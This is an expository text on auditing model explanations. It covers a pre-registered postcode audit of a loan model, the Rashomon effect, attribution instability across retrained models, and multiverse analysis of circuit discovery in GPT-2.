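| Model | Version 4.2. The plan includes a hash (a code that changes if the file does) of the model and its data-preparation software. |
| Inputs | The auditor draws 400 refusals at random from those issued in the 60 days after the regulator posts this plan. Nobody adds more after the first count. |
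| Primary method | Substitution. The auditor reruns each application with all 199 other postcodes, recalculates any field that the lender derives from postcode, and leaves the rest alone. |
| Secondary methods | Marginal Shapley values, with 1,000 approved applicants as the reference and 2,000 random feature orders. LIME, with 5,000 altered copies of each application and the software's default settings. Both treat postcode and the fields derived from it as one feature. |
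| Metrics | For substitution, the number of the 400 refusals that postcode decides. For the secondary methods, the number in which postcode has one of the three largest attributions, ignoring sign. |
| Null model | 99 copies, trained by the lender's procedure on records with randomly reassigned postcodes. The auditor applies the primary method to 400 refusals by each copy, drawn from the same 60 days of applications. |
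| Verdicts | "Shown" if the count is 29 or more and at most four null copies reach the same count. "Below 5%" if the count is 11 or fewer. "Not resolved" in every other case. |
| Combining rule | Substitution alone sets the verdict. The report prints both secondary results beside it, whatever they are. |
| Ties | Features that tie for third place all count as being in the top three. A score exactly at the lender's cutoff counts as a refusal. |
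| Against the claim | The verdict "below 5%". |
| Deviations | The auditor appends each change with its date, the reason, whether anyone had seen results, and the outcome under the original plan. |
| Custody | The regulator posts the plan, and only the regulator can edit the page. |

The limits of 29 and 11 come from 95% Wilson confidence intervals. With 29 of 400, the whole interval lies above 5%, and with 11 it lies entirely below. The count would reach 29 about 98% of the time if postcode really decided 10% of refusals, and about 3% of the time if it decided exactly 5%. The requirement of 20 postcodes excludes applicants so close to the cutoff that a few extreme postcodes would move them across it. A stricter auditor could require only one, as long as they state this in the plan.

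Suppose the auditor finds that postcode decided 32 of the 400 refusals, or 8%, and that one of the 99 null copies also reached 32. The null test from the pilot stage then gives p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02, so the verdict is "shown". Postcode ranks in the top three by Shapley value for only nine of those 32 applicants, and the lender would like the report to lead with the Shapley result, but the plan doesn't allow that. The two findings are compatible, because postcode can be the fourth-largest contribution and still be enough to push an application below the cutoff.

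Suppose instead that the count is 22, or 5.5%, and no null copy comes close. The confidence interval runs from 3.7% to 8.2%, so the verdict is "not resolved". A critic might propose using the comparison with null copies instead, which gives p = 0.01. That is good evidence that the model uses postcode, and it belongs in the report, but it does not show that postcode decides more than 5% of refusals. The lender might propose requiring 40 postcodes instead of 20, which could lower the count to 11 and change the verdict to "below 5%". Either change might sound reasonable to someone who had not seen the plan.

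The auditor can register a second plan for a larger sample of later refusals. If the true share is 5.5%, though, the auditor would need roughly 15,000 refusals to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 5%, and the regulator may decide that the difference is not worth the work.

### What registration made two 2026 studies report

Researchers often compare sparse autoencoders using the kind of score Heap and colleagues examined, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in snippets of text fit a feature's explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule could do better than the language models without using the explanation. The rule was given the number of marks that wrong snippets carry and only counted the marks in each snippet. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

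Chen had registered a test of whether such shortcuts change the ranking of features, using 49 features and a different kind of score. The verdict would be "harm" if scores on the flawed snippets correlated more strongly with the layout of the snippets than with scores on clean text. The correlation was 0.51 with layout and 0.73 with the clean scores, so the registered verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown". The paper's abstract states that published orderings "are not shown to be wrong", although it would have been easy to conclude from the earlier findings that they were.

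Other registered tests in the same paper ended similarly. In one, a small trained scorer would have counted as relying on a shortcut if it kept half its score when the explanation was blank. It kept 12%, so the outcome was "not shown". Another tested whether a shortcut differed between two autoencoders by as much as their published scores, which were 0.03 apart. The difference was 0.028 in the opposite direction, with an interval too wide to show whether it was as large as the published gap or smaller, and Chen reported it as "not resolved".

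The less sensitive a test is, the less informative a result of "not shown" is. Chen planted a layout cue in clean data to see whether the test would detect it, and the test returned "harm" in none of 200 draws at any strength. But the cue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect, and the test's sensitivity on real data is still unknown. An auditor can measure that sensitivity in the pilot by running the test on copies of the model that depend on postcode to different degrees.

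Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, reports a registered prediction that failed. Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Pinto measured how the strength needed for half the full effect shifts when a model moves from ordinary chat to working as an agent with tools. One predictor had ranked these shifts perfectly, first across four models and then across five. Pinto then registered a prediction that the shift for a sixth model, Gemma-3-12B, would be positive and, once normalised, the largest of the six. The shift was strongly negative, and Pinto calls the predictor refuted. A perfect ranking of five models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of being right, and a researcher who tries several predictors is more likely to find one that matches by chance.

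A screening rule that Pinto had fixed beforehand also removed the largest positive shift in the study, because the model's output had become incoherent at the strengths that produced it. This weakened Pinto's own claim that shifts occur in both directions, which is now supported by only one model.

Pinto then checked all 299 registered decision rules against the analysis code. For two rules in a completed study, the code could not output either registered verdict. Pinto wrote the missing code and both predictions came true, but the paper notes that the test was not blind because the data were already known. The loan auditor can look for the same fault by running the plan's code on one pilot copy that uses postcode heavily and one that ignores it. If the code gives both copies the same verdict, something is wrong with the plan.

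### Objections

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and researchers may not yet have a hypothesis to register. They can label the work as exploratory and test any resulting hypotheses on fresh inputs. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as pre-registered, post hoc with a rule written before running it, exploratory, or pilot. After seeing the data, Chen noticed that a simpler rule scored 0.905 without using the number of marks on the wrong snippets. Chen then froze the rule and registered a test on 500 new features, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. There were too few new runs to repeat the test for a second model, so the finding for that model is still labelled post hoc.

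The objection has less force for an audit, which starts with a question, but it still applies to unexpected findings. If the auditor notices that postcode seems to matter only for people who rent, they can report this as a lead and write a new plan to test it on later refusals.

A more serious worry is that someone could look at the results privately and then write the plan. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) publishes the times when its researchers fixed each rule and obtained the first result, which in one case are 12 minutes apart. The researchers concede that this record "establishes order, not independence", because they kept it themselves. The registered predictions in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) have timestamps and hashes, but they too exist only as local records. A hash proves that a file has not changed, but someone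 could hash ten plans and later produce only the one that worked.

A public registry that refuses withdrawals deals with the ten plans, but not with the private look. A better defence against the private look is to have the auditor choose the inputs, especially applications submitted after the plan is posted. Even then, a lender may know from past applications which methods tend to hide the influence of postcode, so the auditor should choose the methods too. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* discloses a similar weakness. Its test data were sealed, but its researchers already knew from two earlier studies which way the results were likely to go.

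Finally, registration does not fix a bad method. If psychic abilities do not exist, about 5% of the registered parapsychology hypotheses should have succeeded by chance, yet 16% did. Such strict rules make flexible analysis an unlikely cause. Wiseman and Watt point to flaws that a plan may not fix, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up ordinary sensory cues.

People can also exploit this deliberately. Maziarz uses the term "pre-hacking" for registering whichever design is likely to produce a publishable result. A lender could similarly register the same-postcode comparison described earlier, which can never show an effect of postcode. Such a plan would be useless, however early and precise it was. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and registering a plan in advance can too. Before accepting any plan, the regulator should have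 the auditor run the whole plan on pilot copies known to use postcode, and reject it if it doesn't detect that use.

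## Checking whether an explanation survives retraining the model

The audit plan covers one version of the lender's model, but lenders retrain their models as new records come in. The next version might be just as accurate, but the explanation for the same refusal might be different. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his definition that many different functions give "about the same minimum error rate". Breiman worried that two statisticians could each fit a model that passed the usual checks, then draw different conclusions about how nature works.

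### Equally accurate models with opposite explanations

The Rashomon set makes "equally accurate" precise. For a class of models F and a loss function L, which measures error, it contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε},

where L* is the lowest loss of any model in the class. The class could be all linear models, for example, or all neural networks of a certain design.

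Suppose the lender uses two inputs, postcode risk and a risk score based on local house prices, to predict how much money it will lose on a loan. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The true amount lost is the average of the two inputs plus random noise with a variance of 1. The table compares three models on an applicant who scores 2 on both inputs, with SHAP values measured against the average applicant.

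| Model's prediction | Mean squared error | Attribution to postcode | Attribution to house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode risk | 1.01 | 2 | 0 |
| House-price risk | 1.01 | 0 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, all three models are in the Rashomon set. They all predict 2 for this applicant, and SHAP describes each model correctly, but its explanations of the first two are opposites.

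However, the models' predictions differ for some applicants. About 5% have postcode and house-price risks that differ by at least 0.4. For an applicant with a postcode risk of 2 and a house-price risk of 1.6, the three models predict 2, 1.6 and 1.8. With a cutoff of 1.9, the applicant would be refused only under the first model.

The two attributions add up to 2 in every row. House prices depend on location, so an auditor can treat postcode and the fields derived from it as one feature, as the registered plan does, and get the same answer from all three models. Grouping would not help if postcode's near-duplicate were something like income, because the total would mix a legitimate reason with a suspect one.

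### Reporting a range or a partial order

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a feature's importance as a range in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019). They define a single model's reliance on a feature as its error after the feature's values have been shuffled among people, divided by its original error. A reliance of 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged. The range, called model class reliance, runs from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set.

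In the example, shuffling postcode raises the first model's error from 1.01 to 2.99, a reliance of 2.96. The second model's reliance is 1, and the third's is 1.5. Across all linear models within the tolerance, reliance ranges from about 1, where the model ignores postcode, to about 3, where it depends on postcode heavily.

House prices have the same range. Shuffling both features together roughly triples the error of every good linear model, so the lender needs at least one of them. The separate ranges could suggest that it needs neither, so an auditor should also calculate the range for groups of correlated features.

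Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply the same idea to explanations of single predictions. For linear models, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best model, which gives an exact formula for the range of any attribution. The weight on postcode here can lie anywhere in

0.5 ± √ε × √(1/(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.98, that is 0.5 ± 0.5025. This applicant's postcode attribution is twice the weight, so it ranges from just below 0 to just above 2. The total for the two features ranges only from 1.8 to 2.2.

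Laberge and colleagues report only the statements that hold for every good model, instead of giving ranges. They first drop any feature whose attribution is positive in some good models and negative in others. They then call one remaining feature more important than another only if its attribution is at least as large, ignoring sign, in every good model. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unranked.

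They illustrate this with five neural networks of similar accuracy, trained on data in which two features play symmetric roles. Four of the networks gave the second feature the larger attribution, and so did the average of all five. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate. The partial order doesn't rank those two features against each other, but it places both above a third, as all five networks did.

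The method can also drop a feature that looks important in a single model. In a house-price example, having no garage clearly lowered the best model's estimate for the cheapest house. But the sign of this effect differed across the good models, so the method leaves the garage out of the partial order.

The tolerance can decide what the auditor finds. In the loan example, with a tolerance of 0.01, the postcode attribution can fall just below zero, so postcode drops out of the partial order. With a tolerance of 0.0025, the attribution lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the auditor can report that this applicant's postcode counts against them in every good model. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many statements survive at each tolerance and choosing a point where a small increase would change little. Because this requires looking at the explanations before choosing the tolerance, an auditor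 should do it on pilot data and write the chosen tolerance into the plan.

Requiring unanimity is cautious only if the auditor has examined the whole set of models. Laberge and colleagues give methods for doing this with additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, the auditor has to train a sample of models, and a network outside the sample might contradict those in it.

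### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all the properties that users want. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
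- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features.

The theorem assumes that two models in the class, f and f′, put features j and k in opposite orders, with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). The proof is short:

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Since it is complete, it places one feature above the other, say j above k.
2. Since it is stable, it does so for f′ as well.
3. Since it is faithful to f′, it must place k above j, which is a contradiction.

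If it had started with k above j, the same argument would apply with f in place of f′.

Completeness matters less here than the theorem suggests. A ranking that is faithful in this sense must order every pair that the model orders, so it would conflict with stability even if it were allowed to be incomplete. The three-way trade-off appears if faithfulness means only that the ranking never contradicts the model. In that case, a partial order can leave j and k tied without contradicting f or f′, so giving up completeness solves the problem.

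Opposite orders of importance are unavoidable when two features, j and k, play the same role in the data. If a model relies more on j, swapping the two inputs produces another model with the same expected error that relies more on k. Caraker and colleagues present this as a result about correlated features, but correlation alone is not enough. They retrained models on 32,581 loans in which age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and the order of those two features never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

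Judging by the number of records, this seems to be the dataset on which SHAP and LIME disagreed about home ownership. If so, an explanation can survive retraining and still change completely when you switch methods.

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only that two models with opposite orders exist. The full set of 305 theorems uses 16 axioms, some of which are much more doubtful. For example, one group of axioms, which describes how often boosted decision trees split on each of two correlated features, implies that at a correlation of 0.9 the tree model uses the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was 1.30 for trees of depth three and 2.49 for trees of depth ten. Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the axioms, but only experiments can test whether the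 axioms are accurate.

### How often retraining changes the ranking

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets (68%). The share was 93% among datasets with 20 or more features and 35% among those with fewer features.

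With 20 models, a pair counts as unstable when at least three models disagree with the majority. Its flip rate, defined in this audit as the chance that two randomly drawn models disagree, is then at least 27%.

The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of features. The survey set no minimum for how important those features had to be. Datasets with more features have more pairs that can be unstable, which probably explains part of the difference between large and small datasets.

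Caraker and colleagues call the 68% figure conservative because a sample of 20 models can miss real instability. But a fairly stable pair can also look unstable in a sample that small. If 5% of all possible retrained models disagreed with the majority about a pair, a sample of 20 would cross the threshold about 7.5% of the time, and many datasets have dozens of correlated pairs where this could happen. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

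Caraker and colleagues simulated loan refusals, a case closer to the audit. They trained 25 models on invented applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason for refusal depended on which of the 25 models was used.

### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains multiple models and averages each feature's importance over them. In one experiment on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking of correlated features reversed 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% of the time with averages of 25. Resampling the explanation of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, as expected if the instability comes from training.

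Averaging does not produce ties by itself. If two features are truly interchangeable, their averages will still differ slightly, and the direction of the difference will be random however many models the auditor trains. The auditor therefore needs a test to decide when a difference is large enough to report. For each retrained model i, let Dᵢ be the importance of postcode minus the importance of income. The paired Z-test calculates

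Z = |D̄| / (s/√M),

where D̄ is the average difference and s is its standard deviation across models. If Z is below 1.96, Caraker and colleagues report the two features as tied.

Suppose five models give differences of 1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1, so Z = 0.5 × √5 = 1.12 and the features count as tied.

To find out how many models would settle the order, the auditor can use the formula

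M = 2.71 × variance / gap²,

where the variance is that of the differences and the gap is their true average. The constant is 1.645², which limits the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%. With a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.5, M = 2.71 × 1/0.25 = 10.84, so the auditor needs 11 models. A single model would get the order wrong 31% of the time.

With 11 models, the averages would probably be in the right order, but Z would be about 1.66 on average, so the test would usually still report a tie. For an 80% chance that Z exceeds 1.96, the auditor needs about 32 models.

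A pilot of five models also gives only a rough estimate of the gap. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is −0.7 to 1.7, so the true order might be the reverse. The threshold of 1.96 is also too low for five models. Two equally important features would pass as different about 12% of the time, and a threshold of 2.78 would reduce that to 5%.

The evidence for DASH is weakest for highly correlated features, where it is needed most. In a dataset of tumour measurements, the order of two features with a correlation of 0.98 reversed 45% of the time with single models and 30% of the time with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report that the rate fell to zero with averages of 50. But by their formula, this pair needs averages of about 120 models, and averages of 50 should still reverse about 14% of the time. They trained only 50 models, so the rate may be zero because there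 was a single average of 50 and nothing to compare it with.

An average attribution can also match none of the retrained models. If half of them give postcode an attribution of 2 and half give it 0, the average is 1. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, recommend publishing a measure of spread with every averaged attribution, such as the standard deviation or how often the feature reaches the top k. For the postcode question, the auditor should average signed attributions, not absolute values.

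### What makes retrained models differ

Explanations depend heavily on the model family. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared explanations from four kinds of tree model and logistic regression on test cases for which all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation between explanations averaged 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons.

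In a dataset on income, for people about whom both models agreed, boosted trees consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Only the logistic regression's explanations would alarm an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

One reason for the gap is that a linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, while a tree can make the effect of one feature depend on another. But logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the tree models, which might put it outside a strict Rashomon set. Part of the disagreement may also come from the explanation method, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two can fill in missing features differently.

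The same study concludes that training randomness explains nothing, because boosted-tree models trained with different seeds on the same data had a rank correlation of exactly 1. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost, the software used to train them, ignores the seed unless the user switches on random sampling of rows or columns, so the study was probably comparing each model with a copy of itself. The study's neural networks, which do depend on the seed, had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons with each other.

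Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness in neural networks: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying one source at a time, and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, the overlap between the networks' top features generally fell most when the initial weights changed. On images, the three sources differed much less in their effect.

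Changing the initial weights also tended to produce the smallest Rashomon sets on tabular data, because accuracy varied more between networks. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations disagree.

In a retraining test, an auditor should resample the training records as well as change the seed, because a lender that trains without random sampling would pass any test that changes only the seed. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the records, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when they varied only the software's internal sampling.

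The auditor should measure importance on the same applicants for every model. On the tumour data, unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435 when every model was explained on the same test cases. The auditor should also rerun the explanation method on one fixed model to see how much variation comes from the method itself. For neural networks on these data, rerunning the method made 11% of pairs unstable, compared with 87% when the networks were retrained.

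### Which models the question is about

Whether instability matters depends on what the auditor is claiming.

| Claim | Models to examine |
|---|---|
| Version 4.2 refused this applicant because of postcode | Version 4.2 only |
| The lender's way of training tends to produce models that depend on postcode | Models retrained by the lender's procedure |
| Postcode helps to predict default | Good models from several families |
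| The lender could predict default as well without postcode | Any good model that does without it |

For claims about the world or about a modelling practice, how much the explanation varies across retrained models is part of the finding. An explanation that disappears when the lender retrains its model provides little evidence about borrowers in general.

A refusal that has already happened is different because one particular model made it, and averaging explanations over several models does not explain that model's decision. Laberge and colleagues point out that for SHAP and similar methods, averaging the attributions of several models gives exactly the attribution of the averaged model. In the opening example, averaging the explanations of the first two models gives 1 for each feature, which is the correct explanation of the third. If the lender used the first model, house prices had no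 effect on the refusal, and a letter that gave them as a reason would be wrong.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaged explanations for refusal letters, so that an applicant's reasons do not depend on a random seed. But the reasons did depend on the seed, since a different seed would have produced a different model. An averaged letter would therefore be more consistent but less accurate about why the applicant was refused. Elsewhere they acknowledge that a single deployed model has a reproducible ranking, and for debugging such a model they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

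They also argue that using SHAP to look for discrimination through a proxy is a coin flip when the proxy is nearly interchangeable with a permitted feature. But the randomness comes from training the model, not from auditing it. If one version relies on postcode and the next on income, an auditor who flags the first and clears the second is right both times. Two auditors who examine the same version with the same settings should agree.

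The loan auditor could therefore report one result for version 4.2 and another for the lender's practice. The registered plan tests version 4.2 by substituting postcodes. To test the lender's practice, the auditor could retrain 25 copies on resampled records and apply the same substitution test to each. If postcode decided more than 5% of refusals in 22 of the 25 copies, the estimated share of retrained models above that threshold would be 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 96%. That would be a good reason to expect the same problem in the next version. The verdict on version 4.2 would still depend on its own test, because it could be one of the exceptions.

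Other good models can still matter to a refused applicant. If an equally accurate model does not use postcode, the lender cannot defend using it by saying that accuracy required it. The low end of model class reliance helps show whether such a model exists, as long as the auditor also checks that the alternative does not depend on a near-duplicate of postcode.

### Choosing a model that people can read

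If the lender's model were short enough to read, an auditor could find out whether it uses postcode without needing attributions. Rudin argues that, because of the Rashomon effect, lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions can often use such a model without losing accuracy.

The argument starts with noisy outcomes such as loan repayment, where two people with identical applications may differ in whether they repay, so no model can predict default perfectly. Noise makes models generalise less well, which leads analysts to use simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. When the set of such models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it is also likely to contain simple models, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely. Rudin says that this may apply less where the right answer is nearly certain, as in recognising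 a chair in a photograph.

Rudin's experience began with predicting manhole fires in New York from very noisy records. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the simpler model, so their comments helped the team correct the data.

The lower accuracy of logistic regression in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* doesn't settle Rudin's argument, because Rudin regards plain linear models as too simple for many problems. Rudin prefers small decision trees optimised for accuracy, or additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature. The comparison included neither. A lender can test the argument on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors with those of its current model.

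The Rashomon effect also applies to readable models. Researchers can now list every accurate small decision tree for some datasets, and the list can be long. One tree might split on postcode, another on house prices and a third on income. A lender still has to choose one, and that choice can determine who gets a loan.

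## Varying the settings of a single tool

Suppose the auditor stays with version 4.2 of the lender's model and explains it with LIME alone. The explanation can still change, because someone has to choose how many altered copies of each application LIME makes, how far it alters them and how heavily it weights the closest ones.

### Counting how often the claim changes

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every combination of settings that a competent person could defend and reports all the results. Mahale credits the idea to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed it for psychology in 2016. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had exposed the underlying problem in *False-Positive Psychology*, later designed the specification curve, a chart that plots such results in order and marks the settings used for each one underneath. If every result that clears the lender is marked as using LIME's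 narrowest neighbourhood, readers can see that this setting is responsible.

Suppose the auditor runs LIME with ten different settings. Six say that postcode counted against the applicant, three say it made no real difference, and one says it counted in the applicant's favour. The modal share is the fraction that support the most common claim, 6/10 = 0.6. The flip rate is the chance that two different specifications lead to different claims:

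F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications, n is the number that make a given claim, and the sum runs over the claims. Here the sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6.

The two figures are equal only by coincidence. The modal share measures how much support the reported claim has, and the flip rate measures how often two auditors would reach different claims if each picked a defensible setting at random. If the four dissenting specifications had all made the same claim, the flip rate would be 0.53, and if they had made four different claims, it would be 0.67. The modal share would be 0.6 in both cases.

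How bad a flip rate is also depends on the number of possible claims. When many specifications are spread evenly over k claims, the flip rate approaches 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim and 0.89 for nine possible claims. A flip rate of 0.45 is therefore close to the worst possible result in the first case and about half the worst in the second.

### A multiverse of circuits

Mahale's study, published in August 2026, applied this to circuit discovery in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. The task was to name the indirect object of a sentence. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The model has 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 other blocks) with 32,491 connections between them.

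Mahale varied seven choices. The last column gives the flip rate that remains if every analyst makes the same choice on that one point.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate once fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for scoring a circuit against the full model | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the signal on a removed connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity used to rank the connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
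| How to corrupt the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Form of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Mahale registered the plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven ranking quantities crashed the software every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed).

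The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers and distributed", had a modal share of 41.1%, and the next most common, "late layers and sparse", had 28.5%. An engineer told to monitor the responsible part of the network would look at the early or late layers depending on which statement they read.

No single rule would have fixed this. Even the most helpful one, requiring everyone to use the same metric, left a flip rate of 59.4%. A standards body could easily have chosen the wrong rule, because the metric accounted for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size. Nearly 79% came from the combination of how the analyst corrupted the prompts and what replaced the removed signals.

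Circuit size explains much of the conflict. In Mahale's counts, 74% of the sparse circuits pointed to late layers and 84% of the distributed ones pointed to early layers, so analysts who keep different numbers of connections tend to name different parts of the network. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

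The 27.1% figure combines circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and about 45% of pairs at that size conflicted. Another 36% had 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and those never conflicted. Few analysts would defend either extreme as a good explanation, since ten connections leave out nearly everything and 10,000 are almost a third of the network. A combination of options may be indefensible even though each option in the grid had a published precedent.

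### Why random circuits looked more stable

Mahale also ran random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones through the same program. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, compared with 73.2% for the discovered circuits, which seems to suggest that circuit discovery is worse than choosing connections at random.

Circuit size again explains the result. A random draw of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components, so the program returns the same statement every time. About 45% of the random circuits were that large, which lowered the overall flip rate for random circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, discovered circuits instead had the lower flip rate, at 27.5% compared with 42.3% for random ones, so discovery does find something out about the model. An auditor who pools results from circuits of different sizes should check whether the conclusion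 holds within each size.

### A threshold for filing a claim

Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file an interpretability claim only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of dissent that the regulator tolerates. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% would require modal shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common statement about GPT-2 had a modal share of 41.1%. Even the simplest statement Mahale tested, which had only two possible versions, reached only 72.9%.

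The provider lists the defensible settings, cites a source for each, publishes the code that turns results into claims, and reports how far the claims agree across settings. This way, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right.

But a false claim can pass this rule if it is consistent across settings. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would pass at any tolerance, because their modal share is 100%. A regulator should therefore also require the claim to beat a null model. Providers could also pad the list of settings. In the LIME example, adding ten settings that barely differ from the six in agreement would raise the modal share from 60% to 80%. It would be safer if the auditor wrote the list, or at least grouped similar settings and gave each group equal weight.

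The figures come from one model and one task. The threshold rule also discarded 52% of specifications. It kept nearly all those scored by comprehensiveness but only 22% of those scored by sufficiency, so comprehensiveness supplied about half of the final claims instead of a quarter. A different mix would have given a different flip rate. Mahale calls the measured rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options, but that doesn't follow, since the missing options might mostly agree with the most common claim.

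Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with criteria for a failed replication. The repeat had not begun when the paper came out on 12 August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

### Settings that change the question

Some of these choices arguably define the question the analyst is asking. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* re-scored the best-known circuit for naming the indirect object. The circuit's discoverers had overwritten everything outside it with average activations and found that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable ways of overwriting the rest of the network gave scores above 100% or below zero.

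Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The same paper also studied a tiny network compiled from a known program, which reports the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection's signal to zero erases the position and changes the output, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count if the signal is instead replaced with the one from another input, because nothing changes, and both answers are right for the kind of removal used. Three search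 methods had seemed to fail on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct answer using the same kind of removal as the search.

Perhaps, then, many of Mahale's conflicts were between analysts asking different questions. The table gives this only limited support. Fixing what replaces a removed signal lowered the flip rate by three percentage points, and fixing how the prompts are corrupted lowered it by two. But Mahale fixed them one at a time, and fixing both at once might have a larger effect.

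### Noise or several right answers

Analysts who agree on the question and the settings can still get different circuits if they use different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. When they calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast gradient approximation that most analysts use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Analysts average these noisy scores and then apply a cutoff, so a small change in a score can move a connection into or out of the circuit.

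To test how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8, which corresponds to sharing about 89% of connections.

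They also tried seven configurations of the search on a small Llama model. In one task, the model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the configurations produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so by that measure they were equally good. Yet their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. The results for naming the indirect object are little evidence about the stability of explanations that work, because every configuration's circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

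Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one explanation. The lender's network could have this second problem. Suppose two of its internal units each carry the postcode risk, and it refuses an applicant if either unit is active. A circuit containing either unit alone would reproduce every decision, so data from more applications could never help us choose between the two circuits.

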